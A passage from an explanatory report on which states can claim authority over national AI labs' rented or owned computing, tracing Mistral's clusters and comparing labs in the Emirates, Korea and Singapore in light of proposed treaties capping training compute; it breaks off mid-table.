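# Foreign cloud providers and the control of national AI labs

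## The states that can claim authority over an AI lab's computing

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop AI models, need more computing than most of them can afford to build. Many labs outside the United States and China therefore rent it, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These are the largest hyperscalers, companies that rent out computers in very large data centres around the world. A lab may then have its staff in one country and its machines in another, run by a company based in a third. The governments of all three countries can claim some authority over what happens on those machines, and they may want different things.

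A lab in Paris might rent chips in Sweden from an American company. This example simplifies the case of Mistral AI, the best-known French lab. Its technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, says in CoreWeave's customer story *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* that its models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure". CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in AI, keeps some of its chips in Sweden. Mistral AI says on its help pages that its servers are in Sweden too, but this does not prove that they are the same machines.

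If the French government wanted such a lab to train a more powerful model and the US government opposed it, which government would get its way? And if both wanted the lab to stop, whose promise to stop it would count?

### Training, fine-tuning and serving

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers process an enormous body of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that training ChatGPT would take about 288 years on a single graphics processor (GPU) from an ordinary high-end computer. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 GPUs and finished in days. Barnett (2026), in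 *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may now take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. The chips also have to work together as one machine. NVIDIA, the American company that designs them, lists fast links between chips and reliable management among Mistral's requirements for a cloud provider.

Fine-tuning is a further, usually smaller, round of training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes how it behaves. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. According to Barnett, a few GPUs are enough to run one copy of a frontier model. A popular service runs many copies at once, and Lehdonvirta notes that it may need more computing than the training did.

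Because of this difference in scale, a government that can deny a lab its big cluster can stop the lab from developing its next model. It has much less control over the lab's last model, because the weights are files that are easy to copy. Barnett puts the size of the top open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Owner, operator and user

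A lab that rents from a cloud provider never receives the hardware. Its engineers load their data and code and run their jobs over a network, while the provider's staff maintain the machines. CoreWeave describes automatic health checks and technicians on call around the clock. That service is a large part of the attraction for a young company with few staff.

The building can belong to a third company, separate from the lab and the cloud provider. EcoDataCenter (2024), a Swedish company, announced that it would house thousands of CoreWeave's Nvidia chips, and CoreWeave (2026) reported a similar arrangement with another Swedish firm, Conapto, at two sites in Stockholm. The Swedish firm provides the hall, the American firm runs the cloud inside it, and the lab is a customer of the American firm. The company that matters for questions of authority is the operator, meaning the one that runs the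 data centre or its cloud service and can grant or cut access, whether or not it owns the building. In the Paris case, the operator is mainly the cloud company. The landlord could presumably turn off the power, but that would shut down other customers' machines as well as the lab's.

These roles can also change. According to EcoDataCenter (2026), Mistral will install its own computing equipment at the Swedish company's site in Borlänge from 2027, with no American operator in between.

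### Four states, and two grounds for a claim

In the Paris case, the lab's home state is France, where the company has its legal seat and leadership. The host state is Sweden, where the data centre is located. The United States is both the provider's home state, since the operator has its headquarters there, and the state that supplies the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data-centre projects outside the United States, found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips could be identified. A country can therefore replace an American operator with one of its own and still depend on American chips.

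Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, in a paper that circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), divide the subject in much the same way. They ask how much AI computing is located on a country's territory, and what nationality the data centres' owners and the chip vendors are. Their scheme describes the machines, so it leaves out the home state of the lab that rents them. An analysis of what a lab may develop must also include that state.

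International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, that is, authority to apply its law to a matter. Two matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. Richardson and colleagues take both principles from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a standard American summary of the field. They describe the operator of a data centre as a possible "jurisdictional hook", because an American operator gives the American government a legal basis, which it would otherwise lack, for applying its law to a data centre in Sweden.

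Sweden has a claim by territory, and the United States has one by the nationality of the operator. France has a claim by the nationality of the lab, and also by territory over the engineers who start the training run from Paris. The words about "substantial effects" could give many more states a claim, since a government that feared a dangerous model might argue that its country would feel the effects wherever the training took place. The supplier of the chips doesn't fit neatly under territory or nationality, because American export rules apply to the goods themselves, even abroad. Richardson and colleagues think those rules are probably the most far-reaching power the United States has over AI in other countries, followed by its authority over the operators.

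### Why a claim is not yet control

Neither principle settles whose claim prevails. Richardson and colleagues state that several governments may have overlapping claims to the same data centre, and that whether a claim gives a government actual control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states.

Each government would have a different way of trying to stop the run. Swedish police can enter the hall. French officers cannot enter without Swedish consent, but the lab's directors live in France, where a court can punish them. American officials have no more right to enter than the French do, but they may not need to, because they can send an order to the operator's headquarters. If the law supports the order and the company obeys it, someone there can end the lab's access remotely.

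If France wanted a training run to continue, it could encourage, pay or even instruct the lab, but none of this would reopen a cluster that the operator had closed. Any one of these governments with real control over the people or the machines can stop a run, but it can continue only if all of them allow it.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty over computing as operational control, the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and act on them. By that standard, a company with no legal authority may have more control than a ministry with plenty, and the ministry's control depends on what it can get from the company. Richardson and colleagues also expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries over claims made through its operators, as it did after passing the CLOUD Act, a law on access to data that American companies hold abroad.

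### What a restraint agreement would ask

The question matters in practice because some researchers want states to limit or forgo the development of the most capable AI by treaty. No such binding agreement exists. The usual proposal is to cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a hypothetical version signed by the NATO members and China, with some weaker states outside it. There is little consensus on the level of the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four don't specify a cap, and the other four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

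A cap needs extensive enforcement. In Barnett's outline, states would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what the chips are doing, track the production of new ones and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also have to let their rivals inspect all this. People could still use existing models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft text. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of a finished model, including fine-tuning, would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored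 facility.

The limit on chips matters as much as the limit on FLOP because the number of chips determines how quickly a lab can reach a given total. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would take a little over two days. The agreement therefore restricts the use of large clusters, which the Paris lab does not own.

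Article I of the draft requires each party to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", but doesn't make clear which state would have to keep that cluster within the limit. The cluster is within Sweden's borders. By the nationality principle, the run is within French jurisdiction because the lab is French, and within American jurisdiction because the operator is American. The draft defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction". All three states could be responsible, or each could claim that the duty belongs to the other two.

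The sentence "France forgoes frontier AI" is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that the French state will not build a frontier model itself. The state would give up little by this, because companies build the models. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying of the technology that "this is not a state project". The sentence might also mean that France allows no large training run on French soil, in which case the Paris lab can continue its training in Sweden. Or it might mean that France forbids its companies to train such models anywhere.

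Even this last and strongest reading assumes that France had something to give up. If Washington could have ended the lab's run anyway, France would be giving up something it had only as long as Washington allowed it, and other governments may not see why they should compensate France for it. France might not keep it by staying out of the treaty either, because the draft by Scher and colleagues denies non-parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The French promise would still mean something, because the United States could cut off the lab only to the extent that the lab relies on American suppliers, while a French prohibition would apply to the company whatever machines it used.

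### Two answers

One school of thought holds that the cloud provider's home state has authority over a lab's computing. Lehdonvirta made an early case for this in 2023, writing about Britain. Nearly every independent lab had come to depend on a hyperscaler, he argued, and a country whose labs run on foreign infrastructure may lack the autonomy to steer frontier AI towards its own values and objectives. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* applies this argument to regulation, saying that if a government has no computing to fall back on, others can disregard its rules when they matter most. Buying a product labelled "sovereign" does not help much either. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others add to domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependencies.

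The opposing view is that depending on a supplier falls well short of being controlled by the supplier's government. Even a provider that can cut off a lab's computing cannot tell the lab what to build. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* states that no country can claim complete self-sufficiency in AI, so if dependence meant loss of control, no state would control its own AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Most countries fall somewhere in that range. Suppliers may also have a financial reason to resist an order to cut off a customer, as Microsoft does with Mistral. In July 2026 it agreed to fund Mistral's European expansion without taking new equity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar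 deal*.

Both camps could quote Lacroix, who said that doing without CoreWeave's kind of infrastructure would have delayed Mistral "by at least a few months". That is a serious loss in a fast-moving field, but it would not end the company. The remark comes from a marketing page, and he doesn't say whether the alternative he had in mind was another American cloud, which would leave Mistral just as exposed to Washington. Still, it bears on the two sides' underlying disagreement about how long a lab would be out of action if its provider's government turned against it, and where it could get computing instead.

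Which states can claim authority over a lab's computing is a factual question, and the answer differs from lab to lab. An assessment should first establish where the lab trains and serves its models, who operates the site, and whether this arrangement is typical of labs in Europe and Asia. It should then establish what the operator is technically able to do, since a government can't make a company do more than that, and which law would allow the government to give the order. Because powers on paper often go unused, both findings should be checked against past cases in which a provider cut off a customer. If the threat still seems real, the next question is whether the lab could move elsewhere, and how fast. Negotiators need these answers before they can say which state should have the duty to restrain the lab, and which state has given up something that deserves something in return.

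## Tracing where a lab trains and serves its models

A lab rarely gets all its computing from one source. It may rent a cluster from one company, lease a data hall from another and borrow time on a public supercomputer. Each source can be in a different country and have a different operator, so an analyst has to trace them one at a time. For each, the analyst needs to find out how much computing it supplies, what the lab uses it for, where it is, who owns it, who operates it and how long the contract runs.

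A site's size is best measured by the number of chips and their model, because a figure in megawatts includes cooling, and newer chips do more work with the same power. Ownership may need two entries, one for the building and one for the chips. Contract length matters because an operator can end a lab's access by declining to renew, which attracts less attention than cutting the lab off mid-contract and doesn't breach the agreement.

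### Training, serving and selling

A cloud company's control over a lab depends mostly on what the lab uses its machines for, which company announcements tend to leave unclear. The company can provide machines for training models, provide machines for serving finished ones, or merely list the lab's models in a catalogue for its own customers to run. Only the training machines determine what the lab can develop next. If the lab lost a provider that serves a finished model, it would lose users and income until it ran the weights elsewhere. If its models were removed from a catalogue, it would lose one sales channel.

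Mistral's models are in several such catalogues. Microsoft's Azure cloud was the first outside distributor of Mistral Large, in February 2024. Amazon and Snowflake had followed by May, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision by the CMA, Britain's competition authority. These listings don't show that Mistral trained anything on those companies' machines. In *Mistral 7B*, the paper on the lab's first model, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) thank teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but only for help in making the model compatible with their clouds. They also thank CoreWeave for help with "our cluster", which is a clue to where Mistral trained the model.

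Mistral AI writes in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Those copies would keep running if Mistral lost all its computing capacity, but Mistral could not train their successors.

Training and serving can share machines, though. According to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, the company's software lets Mistral run both on the same cluster. Mistral could presumably move chips from serving to training, which would slow the service for users. An analyst should therefore note the possible uses of a block of chips as well as its current use.

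### Where to look

No single document covers all six items, and some items hardly ever become public.

| Item | Where it tends to appear | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loan announcements, grid-connection notices, chip makers' blogs | The lab's share of a shared site |
| Use | Announcements by lenders and landlords, technical papers | How many chips train and how many serve |
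| Location | Landlords' press releases, grid notices, data-centre directories | The site of a cluster rented from a cloud company |
| Owner | Directories, joint-venture announcements | Who can seize the chips if the lab defaults |
| Operator | Acknowledgements in papers, providers' customer stories, lists of sub-processors | Who holds the administrator's rights |
| Contract length | Now and then a press release, as "multi-year" | Dates, renewal terms, grounds for termination |

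Mistral describes its sub-processors, the outside companies that handle users' data on its behalf, in an online Trust Center. This helps trace where it serves its models, because users' data passes through those companies' machines, but the operator of a training cluster may never appear in the Trust Center.

Grid notices are reliable about a site's size and location but can mislead about a lab's share of it. RTE (2026), the French grid operator, announced a contract to supply a planned campus at Fouju, in the Seine-et-Marne department near Paris, with 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. Mistral, one of the campus's backers, has secured only 96 MW there so far, with an increase to 200 MW planned, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Attributing the full 240 MW to Mistral would overstate its secured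 capacity by a factor of 2.5.

The CMA's decision would be the best document if it were public in full. The CMA obtained the amount of computing under each of Mistral's supply contracts, the names of the suppliers and the length of the Azure commitment, but redacted them at the companies' request. A government that can demand documents can therefore fill in most of the table, while an outside analyst has to work from fragments. Negotiators of a restraint agreement would need the unredacted details.

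### Mistral's rented clusters

Mistral started in April 2023 and signed its first contract with CoreWeave, for H100 chips, the same year. It released Mistral 7B that September, "thanks in part to quick access" to those chips, according to CoreWeave. But the paper "Mistral 7B" also thanks the operators of Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, for "resources and help", without saying how much of the work was done there. The remark by Mistral's technology chief about training "100%" on CoreWeave may therefore be slightly inaccurate for the earliest work. He may also have been referring to later models, since CoreWeave added the words "our models" to his sentence in square brackets.

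An article from the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, reposted by BeBeez, reports instead that Mistral relied on Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud to train its models until 2025. The first-hand evidence is against this. Mistral's researchers and its technology chief both name CoreWeave, and neither credits Google with more than compatibility. The writer may have mistaken catalogue listings for training contracts.

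In February 2024, Microsoft and Mistral began a "multi-year partnership" that gave Mistral access to Azure machines for developing and deploying its next models. Mistral also agreed to distribute its commercial models through Azure, and Microsoft invested €15 million in bonds convertible into Mistral shares. Because the agreement covered development, Azure counts as a training provider, though a minor one. The CMA found that Azure accounted for "a relatively modest proportion" of the computing Mistral had under contract. Most of it came from a source whose name the CMA redacted, very probably CoreWeave.

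British and EU regulators closely examined Microsoft, although a much smaller American company could have done more damage to Mistral's training. The United States had leverage over the lab through either company, because both are under US jurisdiction.

The rented machines seem to have stayed important for longer than the announcements of French data centres suggest. CoreWeave added clusters of H200 and then GB200 chips for Mistral over the two years after the first contract. NVIDIA states that Mistral trained all the models in the Mistral 3 family, released in December 2025, on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The cluster Mistral was setting up near Paris has chips from the later Blackwell generation, so Mistral almost certainly trained those models elsewhere. CoreWeave is the obvious candidate, though other companies also rent out Hopper chips.

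### Mistral's own chips

The move to France began in early 2025. Eclairion, a French data-centre company, would house a new training cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Fluidstack (2025), a cloud company, announced that it would build the cluster with 18,000 GPUs. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) puts the site at 40 MW and describes Fluidstack as London-based. The French lab would therefore use a French data centre and a British cloud company, with no American operator for Washington to give orders to. The article on BeBeez names Scaleway, a French company, instead of Fluidstack, but Fluidstack's own announcement is better evidence.

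Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) announced that June that the lab would also rent out computing capacity, ranging from bare servers to a fully managed platform, on which customers could train and serve their own models. This complicates the tracing, because some of the chips Mistral controlled would from then on be used by its customers.

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to put 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips in the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, says the chips are for training Mistral's own models, training customers' models and serving models. It describes the loan as limited-recourse, which means the lenders can seek repayment mainly from the chips and the income they generate, not from the rest of the company. None of the banks is American. Five are French, HSBC is British and MUFG is Japanese.

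Who operates the site is less clear. Pulse 2.0's *Mistral AI* quotes the company's announcement that it was raising the money "to operate our cutting-edge data center", which suggests that it now runs the machines itself. But Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*, a directory entry, still lists Fluidstack as the GPU cloud provider supporting the cluster. The operator's entry for this site should stay open until somebody establishes which company could cut off the other's access.

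The number of chips is also uncertain. The borrower and the lenders' lawyers both give 13,800, but in mid-2026 NVIDIA described Mistral's first deployment as already running with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems", which use a different chip. Most likely the two figures overlap or one order replaced the other, because a combined total of 31,800 is implausible given Mistral's power supply. Linklaters gives Mistral's powered capacity, including the new chips, as 44 MW, which would leave about 1.4 kW for each of 31,800 chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per chip before cooling. The 13,800 figure is safer to use because two sources give it.

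Mistral's French sites at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis both belong in the table as mixed training and inference sites, with Bruyères-le-Châtel much the larger. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) lists 40 MW for training at Bruyères-le-Châtel and 10 MW for inference at Les Ulis. But the lenders' lawyers describe Bruyères-le-Châtel as serving both purposes, and StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) reports that the infrastructure at Les Ulis also supports the development of Mistral's own models.

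The Swedish site at Borlänge, a €1.2 billion project, is due to open in 2027. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) describes a lease, though its headline could suggest that Mistral will own the site. EcoDataCenter's press release on Mynewsdesk says the Swedish company will "design, build and operate the underlying infrastructure". Since the computers will be Mistral's own, "operate" here seems to refer to the building, with its power and cooling, which would make EcoDataCenter the landlord and Mistral the operator of the computers.

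Ownership of the Fouju campus is more international. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) lists the joint venture partners as Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Shareholders can't switch off the servers, so these stakes don't give the United States or the United Arab Emirates the power to stop a run there immediately. They might give the two states some influence over who gets the next data hall. According to La Clé Publique, Mistral's capacity at Fouju will start in early 2028.

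That date is hard to reconcile with Mistral's target of 200 MW by the end of 2027. The two sites near Paris total a little over 50 MW, and neither company has published the power capacity of the Swedish site. The target may include signed contracts, because Linklaters writes that Mistral aims to "secure" 200 MW by then. If so, the 96 MW at Fouju also counts. Mistral's next target is 1 GW by 2030, which would require fivefold growth in three years.

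EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) records that the European Investment Bank was considering a loan of about €1 billion towards €3 billion of computing for Mistral in France and Sweden. In September Mistral raised a further €3 billion in a share sale led by Samsung Electronics. The company's press release lists more computing for training among the uses, along with research, infrastructure and expansion abroad. But Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (2026) reports that Mistral is moving away from solely building models that compete directly with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. If that is right, a good part of the new capacity may go to serving customers and renting out chips, and megawatts will become a less reliable guide to how large a model the lab intends to train.

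### The July 2026 deal with Microsoft

Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's machines in 2024, and in July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use Mistral's. The press described the second deal in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Stanciuc wrote that Microsoft would "fund" Mistral's growing stock of GPUs, while New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Microsoft as renting infrastructure from Mistral. The difference matters for control because a company that pays to build a data centre might get a claim on it or a say in what happens there, whereas a company that rents space gets the use of some machines.

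According to the joint statement published by Microsoft (2026), Mistral is expanding its European capacity with thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs. Microsoft "will leverage" part of that capacity for AI development and to support its own cloud and AI services. This represents "a multibillion dollar commitment", so Microsoft will be paying Mistral for the capacity it uses.

"Fund" still fairly describes the deal's effect. Mistral told AFP that the deal gives it "greater visibility to speed up the financing and development" of its computing business. A company that has already signed a large customer can borrow more easily, and in that sense Microsoft is also financing Mistral. Microsoft may be paying in advance too, but neither company has said so.

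Microsoft received no new shares in the deal and did not invest in the September round, according to Howcroft and Landauro. Its 2024 bonds would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral at the valuation of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) calls Microsoft "a key investor", which seems to overstate the importance of a holding of that size.

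This gives Washington less leverage than an ordinary cloud contract would. If the US government forced Microsoft to withdraw, Mistral's machines would keep running. The lab would have more chips for its own training but less money to pay for them. How long it could manage without Microsoft's money would depend on its debts. Lenders who rely on the income from a set of chips, as the banks do at Bruyères-le-Châtel, might lose patience within months. They could put real pressure on Mistral, but slowly enough that the French government or another customer would have time to step in.

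Two gaps in the statement limit this reasoning. Microsoft and Mistral haven't said who will administer the machines that Microsoft uses. If Microsoft takes bare servers and installs its own cloud software, part of a European data centre will have an American operator, though not the part on which Mistral trains. They also haven't said how much of the capacity Microsoft will take. Mistral can't use Microsoft's share while the contract lasts, so an analyst should subtract it before treating Mistral's megawatts as a measure of what the lab can develop. The same applies to the capacity that Mistral is asking enterprises to reserve for several years ahead.

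The 2024 Azure commitment may also still be in force, but its length is secret. If it is, the two companies are now each other's customers.

### An invented lab with 20,000 chips

Once the blocks are known, it takes only simple arithmetic to find how much of a lab's computing each state could stop. Suppose a French lab uses 20,000 identical chips, all of them in France. It rents 12,000 from an American operator and 3,000 from a French one, and it owns and runs the other 5,000. (Real chips differ, so an analyst would first have to weight each block by speed.)

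| Block | Chips | Share | Can France stop it at once? | Can the United States stop it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from the American operator | 12,000 | 60% | Yes, by territory | Yes, through the operator |
| The lab's own | 5,000 | 25% | Yes, by territory | No |
| Rented from the French operator | 3,000 | 15% | Yes, by territory | No |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The American figure assumes that US law supports the order and that the operator obeys. The two totals add up to 160% because either government could stop the 12,000 rented chips without asking the other. If those chips were in Sweden, the American share would still be 60%, but France would have territorial control over only 40% and Sweden over the other 60%. France could still order the lab's directors to stop everything.

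An American operator with 60% of the lab's chips may host all of its training or none of it. If the lab trains on those chips and serves its users from the other 8,000, an American order halts all training on the first day. If it does the reverse, the order interrupts service to its users but does not affect training.

The lab could respond by moving its remaining chips from serving users to training. A run that would have taken 90 days on all 20,000 chips would then take 225 days on the remaining 8,000 if they could work as one machine, but they probably couldn't, because they belong to two separate blocks. On the lab's own 5,000 chips, the run would take 360 days, so losing 60% of the chips would make it four times as long.

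American control over the supply of chips takes effect only as installed chips wear out, since an export ban doesn't switch them off. Suppose the 8,000 remaining chips are of evenly mixed ages, each lasts five years, and the lab can't get replacements without American consent. The lab then loses 1,600 chips a year, or 8% of its original total. The share that the United States can take away rises from 60% at the start to 68% after one year, 84% after three and 100% after five.

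The five-year chip life is a guess, and the European Investment Bank cites uncertainty about how long such equipment stays economic as one reason European companies have underinvested in it. If the chips lasted eight years, the American share would grow by five points a year instead of eight. The lab would fall behind sooner than either figure suggests, because its rivals would keep buying. If they doubled their computing every year, then even if all 8,000 of the lab's chips still worked after three years, its computing relative to theirs would be an eighth of what it had been.

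The same calculation can't be completed for Mistral because the number of chips it still rents from CoreWeave is not known. If the 13,800 chips near Paris are all that Mistral runs for itself, and Azure is left out, then another 4,600 chips of similar power from CoreWeave would mean the United States could stop a quarter of the lab's computing at once. If CoreWeave supplies more than 13,800 such chips, the United States could stop over half.

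## How common the dependence is in Europe and Asia

Mistral rents some of its training clusters from American companies and has begun to run others itself. An Emirati institute rented its machines from Amazon, while several Korean labs train on machines that Korean companies run. Singapore's national programme starts from a finished American model and needs very little computing of its own.

### What the labs trained on

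The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute developed the Falcon series of models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the team trained them in Amazon's cloud on up to 4,096 A100 chips, Nvidia's generation before the H100. Training would have stopped if Amazon had withdrawn the cluster. The largest model, Falcon-180B, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

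The machines were probably outside the Emirates too. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of six large cloud providers, including Amazon, to list where customers could rent GPUs in October 2023. The Emirates had three cloud regions, each a group of linked data centres near one city, and none offered GPUs. Amazon could have built a private cluster there that its public listings left out. Unless it did, the Emirati state had no territorial authority over the chips that trained its flagship model, and could give orders only to the institute. This information is three years old, so it's weak evidence of where the institute trains today.

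Lehdonvirta and colleagues also name Britain's Stability AI among the labs with "compute partnerships" with Google, Microsoft or Amazon. American labs rely on outside providers too. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use. But Stability AI's providers, unlike Anthropic's main ones, are subject to a foreign government.

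South Korea has tried to avoid this dependence. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to develop a model that Korean organisations could train and run without depending on a foreign lab. Fifteen consortia applied, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, and the government chose five in August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The state subsidises their computing, data and staff. Every six months it drops the weakest and gives their resources to the rest.

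Two of the five, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, are also cloud companies. RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom launches GPUaaS with Nvidia B200 cluster* reports that they were to lease GPUs to the other three from late 2025 to early 2026. SK Telecom's Haein cluster has just over 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that the state project is using it.

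Upstage has published the most about its training. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists the lab's resources as 480 B200 chips. These probably belonged to Haein, because the Naver Cloud chips on a government list from the same period are H200s. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next model, thanks Lablup, a Korean company, for "building and operating the GPU clusters".

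| Lab | Home state | Model | Operator of the training machines | Public backer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Falcon-180B (2023) | Amazon | Abu Dhabi government | Rented from a US hyperscaler |
| Upstage | South Korea | Solar Open 1 and 2 (2026) | Probably SK Telecom, then Lablup | Science ministry | Domestic |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Contest entry | Probably SK Telecom or Naver Cloud | Science ministry | Domestic |
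| NC AI | South Korea | Contest entry | Probably SK Telecom or Naver Cloud | Science ministry | Domestic |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Contest entry | Probably itself | Science ministry | Domestic |
| Naver Cloud | South Korea | Contest entry | Probably itself | Science ministry | Domestic |
| AI Singapore | Singapore | SEA-LION v4.8 (2026) | Not identified | National Research Foundation | Unclear |

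Mistral would go in a "mixed" group.

The Korean machines have been used to train large models. Solar Open 1 uses 12 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. Solar Open 2 used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP before its final rounds of training. Both exceed the draft treaty's cap. No American company operated the machines, so Washington could not have used one to stop either training run. Seoul could have stopped both, and the contest lets it do this quietly by dropping a lab at the next review.

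American companies are still involved in the Korean project. The chips are Nvidia's, and SK Telecom built the Haein cluster with Penguin Solutions, an American firm, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom launches new sovereign GPU cluster* (2025). The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that Naver Cloud's consortium includes an American start-up, Twelve Labs. A firm that helped build a cluster can't necessarily switch it off, but it may still have access for maintenance, which an analyst should ask about.

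It is also unclear how capable a model a lab can train on domestic machines. In Upstage's own tests, Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 in Korean against 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, about 20 to 200 times as many as Upstage had for Solar Open 1.

Korea already has some of that capacity. An OECD policy database lists 13,136 advanced chips at three Korean cloud companies, about 10,450 of them for government projects. The largest single cluster has 510 nodes, or 4,080 chips at eight per node, which is well short of 10,000. Naver plans to add 60,000 GPUs to its own infrastructure, according to NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*. If enough of them are in one place, a Korean company could attempt a frontier-sized training run without a foreign operator.

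AI Singapore has built on American models, a form of dependence that tracing the lab's machines would not reveal. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the lab adapted Nemotron 3, a family of open-weight models from Nvidia, to Southeast Asian languages. The first stage took less than five days on 32 H200 chips for the smaller model and less than eight for the larger one. By the six-FLOP rule, each run used under 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of what the draft treaty would allow for further training of a finished model. After this stage and a later round of training, the larger model's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

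Thirty-two chips are easy to find, so whoever operated them had little hold over AI Singapore. Nvidia has more, because if it stopped publishing new weights, the lab would have to adapt somebody else's models or stay with the old ones. Nvidia can't take back weights the lab has already downloaded.

Japanese researchers have used both public and private domestic machines. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) reports experiments on TSUBAME 4.0, a university supercomputer in Tokyo, and on up to 256 H100 chips from Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. The experiments used small research models, so they show only that such machines are available to researchers.

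Five of the seven labs in the table are in one Korean contest, whose organisers help pay for the computing and can choose who supplies it. Korea is therefore good evidence of what a government can arrange if it spends the money, but the broader surveys are more useful for seeing what labs do when they have to find their own computing.

### Where the data centres are and who runs them

The Oxford study *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, extended the count of cloud regions, covering nine providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

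The nine cloud providers had 225 cloud regions, 132 of which offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The other nine countries had only chips suited to running trained models. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* groups the same regions by the operator's nationality, which gives a very different distribution from grouping them by location. It puts the number of countries at 32.

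| | AI regions located there | AI regions its companies operate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
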